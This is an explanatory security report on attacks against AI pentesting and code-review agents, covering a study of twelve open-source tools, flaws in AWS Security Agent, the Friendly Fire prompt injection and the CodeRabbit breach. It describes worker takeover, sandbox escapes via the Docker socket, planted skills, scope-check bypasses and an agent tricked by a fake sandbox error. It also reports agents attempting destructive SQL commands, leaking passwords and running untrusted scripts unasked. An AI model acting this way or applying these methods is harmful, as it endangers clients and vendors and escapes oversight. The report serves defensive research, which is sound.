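The researchers have published a defensive tool called BlackSea, based on these techniques, for organisations that want to trap AI-driven intruders.

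### Results for each tool

The researchers took over the worker in all twelve tools and could then use it to attack other systems. The table shows what else they reached. A "hard" foothold is in the tool's code or configuration, so it loads again after a reset. A "soft" foothold is hostile text in saved memory or skills, which works only if the model later reads and follows it.

| Tool | Secrets within reach | Lasting foothold | Access to the operator's machine |
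|---|---|---|---|
| PentAGI | All | Hard | Full, through the container-management socket |
| DarkMoon | All | Hard | Full, through the container-management socket |
| CAI | All | Hard | Full, through a container with every privilege |
| PentestAgent | All | Hard | Full, through a shared settings folder |
| AIRecon | All | Hard | Full, through the shared host network |
| PentestGPT | Model keys | Hard | Listed as full, but with no route given |
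| RedAmon | Model keys and users' past sessions | Hard | Partial, to the machine's internal network |
| METATRON, nebula, xalgorix | All | Hard | Immediate, as they have no sandbox |
| Artemis | Model keys | Soft | None found |
| STRIX | None found | None found | None found |

Nine tools in the paper's summary table let the attacker run code on the operator's machine, but the number in the text is eight. The difference is probably PentestGPT, which is missing from the paper's list of escape methods.

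STRIX did best and was also the most popular, with almost 26,000 stars on GitHub. The tests found no escape, but one may exist, and the attacker still controlled STRIX's worker.

### Keys and commands in one place

Many of the tools keep the orchestrator and the worker in the same container, so anything the agent runs there can read the model provider's key, the database and the saved notes from other tests. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the worker needs none of this.

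RedAmon uses two separate containers, but this is not enough protection because they share an internal key and a network. An intruder in the worker can use that key to fetch every user's past conversations, including target lists and any passwords that testers typed into the chat.

PentestGPT runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and stores Claude Code's settings in a folder that the worker can change. Those settings can specify programs to run when a session starts, so an intruder who edits them can run code as the orchestrator.

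The first of Pasquini and Bazyli's three rules is to assume the worker will be compromised. Operators should keep every secret out of the worker and put the orchestrator on a separate network. If a tool needs a key, the orchestrator should make the request for the worker, much like the credential proxy the NCSC recommends. Instead of using a shared directory, operators should send files through one narrow channel into an isolated folder, where a filter or a person can inspect them.

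The rule also forbids giving the worker the container-management socket. PentAGI's sample configuration does this by default, so anyone who follows the quick-start instructions has the fault. The developers nonetheless promise "complete isolation" in the documentation for vxcontrol's *PentAGI*. They also strongly recommend a separate server for the workers in production or sensitive settings. This would limit the damage, because an intruder who escaped the container would land on a machine without the orchestrator's keys. But PentAGI's *Distributed setup* describes the separate server as an advanced option and directs ordinary users to the standard installer.

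Attackers already use this route. Sysdig, a security company, has described an intrusion in which an AI agent escaped a container through a mounted socket, the first time it had seen an agent do this rather than a person. Researchers have also found the fault in AWS Security Agent, a commercial pentesting service.

### Advisories and replies

Pasquini and colleagues report that the maintainers did not reply. The researchers tested one version of each tool, so later releases may have fixed some of the faults.

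CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, has two relevant entries for PentAGI. OSV's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) covers a sandbox flaw in PentAGI 2.0 and 2.1.0, in the code that controls Docker. When OSV last updated the record in July, the maintainers had not yet accepted a proposed fix. The description is too brief to show whether this is the socket fault from the study, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) credits a different person with reporting it.

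The second flaw, from August, involves the instructions that PentAGI gives its pentesting agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the vendor did not respond to an early warning. It describes the flaw as difficult to exploit, though an exploit is public. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026) listed no fixed version on 1 November and no evidence of the flaw's use in a real attack.

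### Scope checks that miss the traffic

Seven of the twelve tools have guardrails to restrict the agent, and the researchers got past all of them. RedAmon, for example, checks new projects against a list of about 150 sensitive domains, including government sites and banks, and a language model judges each action before the worker receives it. According to its documentation, the block on government, military and educational domains "cannot be disabled".

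An intruder doesn't need to disable these checks, because they apply only to actions the model proposes, and an intruder with a reverse shell types commands straight into the worker. Nothing examines outgoing traffic. RedAmon's interface would show no sign of the intrusion, so the user would have to read the container's raw logs to discover it.

The checks are weak even without an intruder. The researchers found that an agent could run a forbidden scan by saving the command in a script and then running the script, because the check examined only the wording of the action.

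Pasquini and Bazyli's second rule is never to let the model decide when to enforce a policy. They illustrate it with Claude Code, which can run a command inside a sandbox. Their disguised program first tried to contact its server, the sandbox blocked the connection, and the agent concluded that the program was malware. The researchers then changed the program to detect the sandbox and print a false error saying that the sandbox had stopped it from reading a file. The sandbox had worked both times, but the agent believed the error and was able to run the program again outside the sandbox.

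To follow the rule, an operator sends all of the worker's traffic through an egress proxy outside the worker. The orchestrator stores the list of permitted destinations, and only the user can change it. Saving a command in a script then makes no difference, because the proxy receives the same connection either way.

As in the CAI experiment, the agent has to be able to reach the target, so such a filter can't reliably cut the intruder off from the worker. The proxy protects everyone else from the captured worker, but the operator's protection comes from keeping secrets out of the worker.

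Rules about individual commands add more security than the paper claims. It argues that they add little because the worker is disposable, so an intruder who wrecks it gains nothing. But a pentesting agent's commands also affect the client's systems, and the proxy allows even destructive requests to targets in scope. The operator still needs to limit what the agent's login can do on those systems.

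### A compromise that outlasts the engagement

Wiping the worker after a test removes an intruder who is only on that worker. In ten of the twelve tools, the researchers found a way for an intruder to survive by changing something that the wipe does not affect.

RedAmon keeps the code for some of its tools in a folder on the operator's machine that the worker can write to. An attacker can add a few lines to that code. When the operator starts a fresh worker, it loads the altered file and reconnects to the attacker before the agent has done anything.

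RedAmon also has "skills", which are pages of instructions for particular kinds of test. The researchers found that an intruder in the worker could create a new skill for any user. RedAmon adds the skill's description to the prompt for every later request and loads the full text when a request seems to match. The skill is stored in the database, so it survives even if the operator rebuilds all the containers. Unlike altered code, a planted skill works only if the model follows its instructions.

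This is especially serious for a firm with many clients. If it tests an online shop one week and a hospital's internal network the next, an attacker who took over the agent through the shop would then be inside the hospital's network. The hospital may also have told its security staff to ignore the testers' addresses. Poisoned memory can do damage even without giving anyone control. T Y and Nath warn that it may lead an agent to misidentify vulnerabilities and repeat unsafe actions.

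The third rule is to treat everything the worker produces as malicious. The operator resets the worker for every engagement, and a person approves any skills, memories or reports before the orchestrator keeps them. Reports need approval because they may include a script that demonstrates a flaw, which the tester might run on an unprotected computer.

The rule also applies to the plain text that commands return. STRIX marks tool results with its own text tags instead of the structured format that model providers offer. An intruder in the worker can forge the closing tag, so that the rest of the output appears to the model as a user message. The attack on CAI used a similar forgery in text from a web page. The same caution applies to the orchestrator's ordinary code, which might pass hostile output to a database or a shell.

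### Privileges for port scanning

A port scanner finds which services a machine offers. Some of its functions, such as identifying the operating system, require building unusual network packets, which containers can't do by default. Developers therefore give the worker extra privileges, and Pasquini and colleagues found that they often give more than the scanner needs.

CAI's container ran with every available privilege and shared the host's network, and the researchers list four ways to escape it. AIRecon's container also shared the host's network, so an intruder inside it could reach AIRecon's orchestrator, which accepted messages without a password. The orchestrator had a tool for running Python code directly on the operator's machine, and the intruder only had to ask for it in what looked like a normal user message.

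STRIX's worker had the two network privileges common among these tools, yet the researchers found no way to escape from it. This suggests that these two privileges are less dangerous than what tends to accompany them, such as full privileges or an unprotected service within reach. Each extra privilege still gives an intruder more of the shared kernel to attack.

The proposed fix splits the worker into two containers. The agent can run any command in the first, which has no special privileges. The second has the packet privileges but offers only a fixed set of scanning options, so an intruder could request a scan there but not run anything else.

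This works only if the second container's interface checks its inputs. RedAmon already started its port scanner in a separate container, but the service that did so accepted requests without a password and let the sender supply the settings, including which software to start. An attacker could replace the scanner with another program and run it on the host's network.

### What the repairs cost

Some of the repairs have little downside. Moving a pentesting agent's keys to another container or requiring a password for its control interface doesn't make it find fewer flaws. PentAGI's worker doesn't need control over Docker, though its orchestrator needs some to start containers suited to each task. A second server, however, costs money and takes effort to maintain.

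Operators give up more when an agent loses its memory between engagements. PentAGI saves successful approaches for reuse, and RedAmon's agent "never starts from zero", according to its documentation. RedAmon's developers claim that keeping a structured record of the agent's steps, instead of a flat log, improves efficiency by more than 25%. That figure doesn't measure what an operator would lose by wiping the record between clients, because the agent could still keep a structured record during each test.

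Having a person approve each memory would preserve more, but Pasquini and colleagues doubt this is practical because agents save memories far more often than they create skills. They know of no reliable automatic check and suggest sharing as little as possible between engagements. A firm could reasonably keep notes within one client's project, which also helps protect client confidentiality, and let a tester write up general lessons by hand.

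Narrower tools will miss some things. The researchers give the example of a restricted Nmap that lacks the option for running scripts, since an intruder could supply a hostile one. RedAmon's standard scan uses Nmap's scripts to look for known vulnerabilities, so it would lose that check. An operator could restore part of it by installing a few reviewed scripts in the privileged container and letting the agent choose among them by name.

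A strict list of destinations also slows the work, because discovery often turns up new addresses and someone has to confirm that each one belongs to the client before the proxy allows it. Some tests need the target to connect back to the tester, and an intruder can try to use any port opened for this. PentAGI's two-server setup reserves a range of ports for these connections.

Pasquini and colleagues do not report testing whether their complete design withstands their own attacks or measuring how many flaws an agent finds while working inside it.

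## AWS Security Agent: a penetration test of a commercial pentesting service

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a pentesting agent that runs on AWS's own machines. The customer supplies a web application's address, a login and, optionally, the application's source code, and receives a report of the weaknesses the agent found. Pasquini and colleagues could read the code of every tool they attacked, but AWS's customers can't inspect this agent, so they depend on AWS for much of its security.

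AWS previewed AWS Security Agent in December 2025. When it launched the product in March 2026, AWS promised to shorten a penetration test from two to six weeks down to one or two days, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026). In June, AWS introduced a family of security products called AWS Continuum, and it now sells the agent as AWS Continuum for penetration testing. Most of the research uses the older name.

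### Specialised agents and validators

The product consists of several agents and some ordinary software. Based on AWS's description of the design, a test of the online shop from the earlier example would go like this:

1. A sign-in component finds the login page, enters the customer's credentials and keeps the session open.
2. Scanners look over the whole application. One sends web traffic and notes pages that may be vulnerable, and another reads the source code if the customer has supplied it.
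3. Worker agents go through a fixed list of tasks for each common type of flaw. One task might be to check whether a shopper can open another shopper's orders.
4. A planning component uses the results to write new tasks for this particular shop, such as combining a leaked detail with a way to gain more privileges. Worker agents carry out these tasks too.
5. Validators check each suspected flaw. The system then scores the confirmed flaws for severity and writes the report.

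Validation matters because a language model can write a convincing account of a flaw that doesn't exist. Some of AWS's validators are fixed programs, while others are agents that try to exploit the flaw again. Each finding must also include proof that meets criteria security experts wrote for that type of attack. By default, AWS shows customers only findings in which it has high or medium confidence.

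This should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't keep the agent in scope, because validators check whether a finding is true, and a finding about the wrong company's website can be true. Validation can also involve attacking the target again.

### What the benchmark scores measure

AWS tested the agent on CVE Bench, a public collection of vulnerable web applications with 40 critical flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database. The score is the percentage of flaws that the agent exploited.

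| Conditions | Score | Equivalent out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest instructions, and a grader that the agent could consult after every tool call | 92.5% | 37 |
| No contest instructions or grader feedback | 80% | 32 |
| A model whose knowledge predates the benchmark | 65% | 26 |

The grader is a program that reports whether the agent's attack worked. This feedback helps a lot with flaws that give no visible sign when exploited. Real websites don't provide it, so AWS considers the 80% figure closer to real conditions.

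AWS ran the third test after noticing that the agent sometimes recognised a flaw from memory. In one case, the model named the flaw by its catalogue number and then checked whether the conditions for exploiting it were present. The drop to 65% may mean that the newer model had memorised some answers or that the older model is simply worse, according to tl;dr sec's security newsletter issue *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*. AWS's results can't show which explanation is right.

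Even the 65% result may partly reflect memorization, because the flaws were public before the benchmark existed. The worker agents can also search the National Vulnerability Database. Custom-built software has no entries there, so the agent would have to find its flaws without that help.

The scores also leave out false alarms, damage to the target and attacks outside the scope, so an agent that exploits all 40 flaws could still be unsafe to use.

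### Proof of ownership and other limits

A pentest firm can ask a client which systems it owns and write the answer into a contract. AWS has to check ownership automatically for anyone who opens an account, so it requires customers to prove they control a target before the test can start. They can either add a text record to the target's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into network addresses, or make the site return a particular string at a certain web address.

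The customer can then choose which types of flaw to look for and list web addresses that the agent must not test. AWS blocks requests to any address that is neither a target nor on a list of additional allowed addresses. Classmethod's *AWS Security Agent で Cognito 認証を突破する* describes how this block kept the agent from logging in for a user of the preview, because the application's login service was at another address. Adding that address to the list solved the problem.

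Such a login service often belongs to another company. AWS's FAQ lists proof of ownership as a requirement for targets but not for the additional addresses, and it doesn't explain what would stop the agent from attacking a service it needs only for logging in.

Customers can't preview the agent's plan, because the agent develops it during the test, but they can watch the logs and stop the test if it goes wrong. AWS also monitors attempts to reach addresses outside the targets, and it ends every running test in the account if it detects abuse. On 19 August, AWS (2026) added an optional limit on task-hours, the combined working time of the agents. The test stops when it reaches the limit. Because many agents work in parallel, a test can reach a 20-hour limit in far less than 20 hours.

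### Aiming the agent at someone else's site

In March 2026, before the full launch of AWS Security Agent, the researcher Richard Fan published the results of testing it. Fan found five flaws and described four of them, which concerned the ownership check, the sandbox, destructive attacks and passwords in reports. According to tl;dr sec, AWS hadn't yet fixed the fifth. This implies that AWS had fixed the other four, but neither tl;dr sec nor IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) confirms any of the fixes or includes a reply from AWS.

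The flaw in the ownership check is the most serious for outsiders because it let Fan aim the agent at other people's public websites. It depended on the same name having one entry in the public DNS and another in a private directory, which a company can run for its own network only. The owner of a private directory can add an entry for any name, including one that belongs to somebody else. This is normally harmless because nobody outside the network uses the entry.

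AWS Security Agent can test applications inside a customer's private network, so it legitimately works with private directories. Fan manipulated one to interfere with the check, and the agent then tested the public site. tl;dr sec attributes the flaw to how AWS handled domains with the status "Unreachable" and when it checked the DNS record.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program continues as if the check still held. Here the ownership check failed, and the later controls probably couldn't make up for it. The network filter permits requests to approved targets, and AWS's monitoring looks for requests to anything else. Once the system had accepted the victim's site as a target, an attack on that site looked like normal testing.

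IANS, a security research firm, recommends rechecking ownership before every target and action, and stopping the agent if a DNS change or redirect takes it somewhere new. But rechecking helps only if it uses the same DNS directory as the agent's traffic. If the check uses the private directory and the traffic uses the public one, the wrong site will pass every time.

A stricter system would record the network address it verified and let the agent connect only to that address. This would sometimes interrupt legitimate tests, because large websites change addresses often. It would also need a separate rule for sites that share an address with other companies' sites.

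AWS (2026) includes a much weaker check in its instructions for AI coding assistants, which are told to confirm that the user is authorised before starting a test. This may make an honest user reconsider, but anyone who wants to attack a stranger's website can answer yes.

### From a debug message to the host

Fan also put commands in debug messages, the technical notes that a program prints to help its developers. The agent ran the commands in its own sandbox, which gave Fan a reverse shell there with administrator rights. Debug messages suit this attack because they often contain commands and a pentester has good reason to read them closely.

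The context boundary failed when the agent treated the target's text as something to act on, and the execution boundary failed when the harness let the agent run the commands.

The sandbox then failed too, because its container had access to the container-management socket, the same fault that exposed the operator's machine in PentAGI. Fan used the socket to reach the host, a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud, and get the credentials for the host's role. An AWS role is a set of permissions that a machine can use through temporary keys.

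An escape like this from an open-source tool endangers the tester's own computer, but an escape from a commercial service reaches the vendor's machines. The danger to other customers then depends on what else those machines can access. The role's keys would be of little use to an attacker if the role could only write logs in an isolated account, but they would expose other companies' unfixed vulnerabilities if it could read the results of other tests. Neither account of Fan's work describes the role's permissions or mentions access to another customer's data.

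IANS recommends removing the socket, ending the agent's unrestricted administrator rights, and blocking its access to the service that issues the role's keys.

### Destructive tests of a database

SQL injection is an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a website and the site's database runs them. A tester can prove that a site is vulnerable by getting the database to return its version number. Fan found that AWS's agent sometimes tried to delete a whole table instead.

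AWS's FAQ uses almost the same example, saying the agent should extract the version number instead of dropping a table. It describes fixed technical limits on how much traffic the agent can send to a target, but says only that the agent "is instructed" to cause minimal impact. Nothing stops a destructive command if the agent issues one. Neither account reports how often Fan saw this happen.

The command can delete data only on a site vulnerable to SQL injection, so it harms the customers who most need the test. Restricting the agent's login is usually good advice, but it may not protect them. The database runs an injected command with the web application's permissions, even if the agent logged in as an ordinary shopper.

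The customer could remove the application's permission to delete tables, which few shops need in daily use. But the application would still need to change ordinary records, so an attack could change them too. AWS recommends testing only on a copy of the application that isn't in live use, and Fan's finding is a good reason to follow that advice.

Help Net Security's *Cynative* (2026) describes a security agent with a stricter approach. Cynative searches cloud accounts for weaknesses and has read-only access by default. Software outside the model classifies each action before attaching any credential, and denies any action it can't match to a read-only permission. Shaked Zin, a cofounder of Cynative, claims that an injected instruction can corrupt the agent's conclusions but can't make it change anything.

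This works because cloud providers publish lists of the actions their systems accept and the permission each one needs. A custom-built online shop has no such list, and a request that looks like a search may change the database. Cynative also confirms a flaw by reading the settings that make it possible, without exploiting it. AWS's customers pay for proof that an attack works, so a completely read-only agent wouldn't do the same job.

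### Passwords in reports

Fan built an application with a flaw that revealed its users' passwords. The agent found the flaw and copied the passwords into its report without redacting them.

The failure occurred at the boundary between what the worker finds and what the orchestrator keeps. AWS encourages customers to export reports for their security teams, compliance officers and outside auditors, so a password that only the database administrator should have had access to could reach many people. Anyone who steals such a report gets working logins as well as the list of flaws.

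In May, AWS (2026) added scripts that let customers reproduce each confirmed finding. The scripts hide sensitive values, which customers must supply as settings. The announcement is about the scripts, not the text of the findings, so it doesn't show that AWS fixed the problem Fan reported.

Secrets are difficult to redact reliably. Many API keys have a recognisable format, but a password can be any string, and the agent may quote it in the middle of a long server response. The logs need the same protection as the report. *AWS Security Agent のペネトレーションテスト実行ログを CloudWatch Logs で確認してみた* (いわさ, 2026) shows that the customer's log service stores the full text of the agent's reasoning and the code it generates, either of which could easily contain a secret.

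Filling the test copy with made-up users is safer because there are then no real passwords to leak. If a real password appears in a report, its owner has to change it, because deleting the report won't delete other copies.

### The storage flaws of September 2026

AWS security bulletin 2026-105-AWS, *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913*, disclosed two flaws in software that connects developers' tools to the service on 10 September 2026. One is in a plugin, and the other is in an MCP server, a program that lets AI assistants use an outside service through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Nadav Claude Cohen of glow.io reported both flaws.

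When a developer orders a scan, this software archives the source code and uploads it to an AWS storage bucket. Two customers can't have buckets with the same name. The software built the name from the customer's account number, which isn't secret, and didn't check who owned the bucket. An attacker could register the name before the customer did and receive the customer's code. The archive might also contain credentials and a description of the company's servers.

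The bucket flaw has nothing to do with language models. Like the flaw in Fan's case, it arose because the software trusted a name without verifying who owned it. Fan's attack sent the agent to somebody else's website, whereas here the customer's code went to somebody else's storage.

AWS fixed the plugin in version 1.1.0 and the MCP server in version 0.2.0. Customers have to install the new versions themselves and add the fix to any modified copies. Upgrading doesn't recover a bucket name that an attacker has already registered, so AWS also tells customers to check that the bucket belongs to their own account. Those who haven't used the software yet can create the bucket in advance. The bulletin reports no attacks that used the flaws.

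### What customers can check for themselves

When AWS fixes the agent itself, every customer gets the fix at once. The operator of an open-source tool has to notice and install the new version, but can then read the code to see what changed. AWS's customers can read the code only for the software that runs on their own systems.

| Control | What the customer can check | What rests on AWS |
|---|---|---|
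| Scope | Whether requests in the site's own logs match the agent's logs and the agreed limits | The ownership check, and the filter on everything else the agent contacts |
| Sandbox | Very little without attacking AWS's machines | Privileges, the socket, the host's role and separation between customers |
| Findings | Whether a flaw is real, by running the script, and whether a repair worked | Which suspected flaws the validators reject |
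| Secrets | Whether a made-up password appears in a report or log | Redaction, and protection of the data while AWS processes it |
| Plugin and MCP server | The installed version and the owner of the bucket | Writing and announcing the fix |

The agent's logs help customers spot a badly chosen action but, like RedAmon's interface, may not show an intruder's commands. Customers should therefore compare the logs with records that AWS doesn't control, such as the website's own logs.

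Customers should treat the scripts with the same caution as any other output from a worker, by reading each one before running it and running it on an isolated machine.

AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* allows customers to test their own AWS infrastructure without asking first, but the agent's host belongs to AWS. Anyone who wants to repeat Fan's escape should first read the terms of the company's disclosure programme.

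AWS makes customers responsible for having permission to test every system that the test may affect. This is reasonable for the targets they choose, but customers cannot inspect the filter that is supposed to keep the agent on those targets. IANS warns that an unauthorised attack may seem to come from the customer's own cloud account, and advises companies to agree on who is responsible for what before they use such an agent.

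A customer can also limit the damage from a hijacked agent without AWS's help. The agent can run in a private network with no outbound internet access, using a role the customer chooses. If that network contains only a copy of the shop and the role has almost no permissions, a hijacked agent can reach little on the customer's side. In its *Quickstart*, AWS also tells customers to create a separate workspace for each application.

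### Aikido's published controls

Shah's *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design* describes the controls at Aikido, which sells a competing service. These are the company's own claims, and the article doesn't mention any outside test of them.

Aikido plans its tests in one system and runs the commands in another, which has no access to the planning system's secrets. Each agent gets its own sandbox. Customers list the domains that agents may contact, and Aikido blocks all others at the network level. It excludes live production systems by default and requires a review before anyone can add one. In one test, an agent followed the application's behaviour towards a production system, and the network filter blocked the request. Stopping one accidental departure from scope is weaker evidence than stopping a deliberate attack, although Shah presents it as proof that the guardrails work.

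If the separation works as Shah describes, it would address the fault that let Fan reach the host. Aikido also filters DNS lookups, which attackers can use to carry data out of a sandbox that blocks web traffic. According to BeyondTrust (2026), AWS closed such a leak in April 2026 in a different product, its sandbox for AI-generated code.

The article doesn't describe a check that the customer owns the domains on the list, which is the control that failed at AWS. A network filter enforces the list even if it includes domains the customer doesn't own.

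Aikido also has what Shah calls soft boundaries. If an application uses a separate login portal, the agents can reach the portal but have instructions not to attack it. Aikido therefore relies on the model to follow those instructions, just as AWS relies on a model to choose harmless database commands.

Shah is too confident in the argument about prompt injection. An agent without open internet access can still post data on the site under test, as in PortSwigger's scenario, but Shah claims, for example, that such an agent can't send data anywhere harmful.

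Shah also can't see why a customer would plant malicious instructions in their own application, and argues that doing so would affect only that customer's test. Fan did something very similar at AWS and reached the vendor's host. The damage is limited to one customer's test only if the agent can't escape the sandbox, and a dishonest customer can look for a way out.

### When someone else's agent attacks

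Fan concluded that website owners can do little against unauthorised tests by such agents and depend heavily on the vendors' safeguards. A targeted site's owner has no contract with the vendor, can't see the agent's logs and has no button to stop the test. Monitoring the site's public DNS records for unfamiliar proof-of-ownership entries may not help either, because Fan's method used a private directory.

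To the owner, the test looks like any other attack, and the usual defences still work. Patching known flaws and limiting requests from each source will slow an agent just as they slow a person. The owner can also block the addresses the requests come from. Blocking all of AWS would stop the agent more reliably, but would also cut off the many legitimate services that run there.

If the addresses belong to AWS, the owner can report the attack to AWS, giving the times and the affected pages. AWS can end the tests in the offending account, but by then the agent may have been running for hours. Most tests finish within 16 hours, so a report sent the next working day may arrive too late to stop the test.

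Vendors could make this easier by publishing the addresses their agents use and marking each request with a reference number. A site's owner could then recognise the agent at once and find out from the vendor who ordered the test. The ownership check would still matter more, because it is the only one of these measures that can prevent the attack from starting.

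## Security copilots that read untrusted code and logs

Many security agents review code before a company uses it, or read logs to work out why a service has failed, and never attack anything. They still spend most of their time reading text that outsiders can write, and many can run commands or hold keys.

### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US research group, showed that a software library could take over the agent checking it for security problems. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes the attack, which the two researchers named Friendly Fire.

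They tested two coding agents that developers run on their own computers, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5). Neither had plugins or custom settings, but each ran in a mode in which an AI classifier approves commands it judges safe and leaves the rest to the user. Users have to switch these modes on (The Hacker News, 2026).

The researchers copied geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. A note in the README, the project's introductory file, recommended a script as a routine security check. The script mentioned several well-known code-checking tools but also started a hidden malicious program. A harmless file next to the program appeared to be its source code.

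The user had only asked the agent to perform security testing on the library. The agent read the note, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe, and ran the script without asking the user, which executed the attacker's code on the user's machine.

The trick is close to agent-phishing. The note was advice for human contributors, not an order to an AI, and following it looked like a sensible way to do the job. Claude Code had stopped a cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of another library, jqwik, planted an instruction for agents to delete its tests and code.

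At the execution boundary, the only barrier was the classifier, which is itself an AI model, and it let the command through.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. They report that it succeeded "numerous times" but give no success rate. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, or Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source, but both models still ran the program.

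The security review created the danger in this case, because geopy's own code never called the malicious program. A developer who installed the library and ignored the README would have been safe.

The researchers stopped the demonstration once the code had run and did not try to gain more privileges or reach other machines. The Hacker News knew of no real attacks that used the method. The researchers informed both vendors, although the work fell outside their disclosure policies. Neither vendor had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack.

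### Whether security teams should stop using these agents

In an AI Now Institute policy brief, Milanov and Khlaaf advise organisations not to use agentic AI in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. They argue that no update to the models can fix the weakness, that sandboxes also have flaws, and that people who supervise agents stop paying attention. They also consider AI's offensive abilities unproven, which would leave little reason to accept the risk.

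Recent events have undermined the last of these premises. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of the GPT-6 models are strong evidence of offensive ability. Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with AI models of its own. This success shows that giving up defensive agents would mean losing a useful means of detection, though it doesn't show that they are safe to use.

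Researchers disclosed at least two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox in 2026. But an attacker inside a sandbox still needs a second flaw to escape, and Friendly Fire didn't include one. Needing a second flaw would stop many criminals, but the operator of a power grid has to worry about attackers with the resources to get one.

Milanov and Khlaaf did not test human approval. They rely on studies of how people come to trust automated systems. Cyber Security News (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But even a careful person might approve a request to run a project's own security checker.

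The brief's detailed advice is narrower than its headline. It recommends keeping an agent away from untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code, can reach sensitive systems, or produces output that anyone uses to make security decisions. The experiment supports the first two conditions. The third would rule out even an agent that only reads code and writes an opinion, because security reviews exist to inform security decisions. Friendly Fire included no such agent. A false all-clear is a real risk, but scanners and human reviewers also miss problems, and a company can combine several of these checks.

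Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that the flaw exists but disputes the conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames a setup that puts untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in one process, guarded only by a classifier. This explanation fits the evidence better. A team could run the same review on a disposable machine that holds no keys and can contact only the model provider. A malicious library could still corrupt the review, but the machine would hold little to steal.

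Skipping the review isn't safe either. Milanov and Khlaaf themselves cite the Megalodon attack of May 2026, which poisoned more than 5,500 GitHub repositories.

### CodeRabbit: an ordinary tool outside the sandbox

Friendly Fire exposes one user's machine at a time, but Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security found in January 2025 that a review service with many customers can expose all of them at once.

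CodeRabbit reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The company claimed on its website that it had one million repositories under review, and customers had installed its GitHub app more than 80,000 times. The app can read and write code in the repositories a customer selects.

CodeRabbit runs conventional analysis tools and a language model on each pull request. One of these tools, RuboCop, checks Ruby code. Amiet explains in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (2025) that RuboCop reads its settings from a file in the project, and those settings can name extra code for RuboCop to load and run. Anyone who submits a pull request can therefore supply both the settings and the code.

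Amiet signed up for a free trial and submitted such a pull request to a private repository. The code ran on CodeRabbit's production server and sent back the server's environment variables. These included keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, a database password, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

The private key was the most serious loss. Its holder can create access tokens for every customer's installation and use them to read private code, change public code or replace a project's downloads with malware. Each token expires within ten minutes, but the holder can make new ones indefinitely. Amiet confirmed the access on only a couple of installations, to avoid disrupting the service. The headline figure of a million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes some on other platforms, which the GitHub key wouldn't give access to.

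The break-in involved no prompt injection, and the same pull request would have worked on a review service with no AI. While the malicious code was running, CodeRabbit posted a review warning that it posed a critical security risk. A better model would not have prevented the break-in, because RuboCop ran regardless of the model's review.

CodeRabbit had a sandbox for its analysis tools, but RuboCop was running outside it, which the company calls an oversight. The server also passed its secrets to RuboCop, which didn't need them.

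According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the exposed keys within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. An audit found no other service running outside the sandbox, and an automatic check now blocks new services from doing so. The response is headed "No customer data was accessed", but in the text the company claims only that an investigation found no evidence of access.

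Amiet considers it hopeless to look for every way dozens of analysis tools might run a stranger's code. It is better to assume that they will, and to run them in isolation with no environment variables and little or no network access. Pasquini and Bazyli used the same reasoning when they assumed that an attacker will take over a pentesting agent's worker.

### One vendor, many customers

Qodo, a competing review service, had the same problem as CodeRabbit. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes running code on Qodo's server, which would have given an attacker write access to its customers' repositories. Amiet also obtained a key with administrator rights over Qodo's AWS account. In *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure*, Qodo reports that it fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Some other vendors never answered Amiet, who wrote in August 2025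 that their products were still vulnerable.

Companies can instead run the agent in their own automated workflows. Microsoft (2026) examined one such product, the version of Claude Code that responds to activity on GitHub. It removed secrets from the environment of any command the agent ran, but its file-reading tool had no such protection. A malicious comment could lead the agent to read the same secrets through that tool. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128.

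As with CodeRabbit, the isolation covered every route except one. Here, though, the attacker had to manipulate the model. The damage was smaller because each workflow holds only its owner's secrets.

The process that handles pull requests for a review service doesn't need the master key to customers' code. A separate system could hold the key and issue the process a token for only the repository under review. An attacker who took over the process would then gain access only to that repository, which in Amiet's test was the attacker's own.

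In later security updates, CodeRabbit says it encrypts its stored copies of code with a different key for each customer, but someone with the app's private key could still fetch the originals from GitHub. Customers can limit their exposure by selecting only the repositories that need reviews, and by checking recent changes and downloads after a vendor reports a breach.

### Log entries that outsiders write

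Strangers write parts of a company's logs, even though the logs look like the company's own records. When someone visits a website, the server usually records the page they asked for and the name of their browser, and the visitor's software can send any text for either one.

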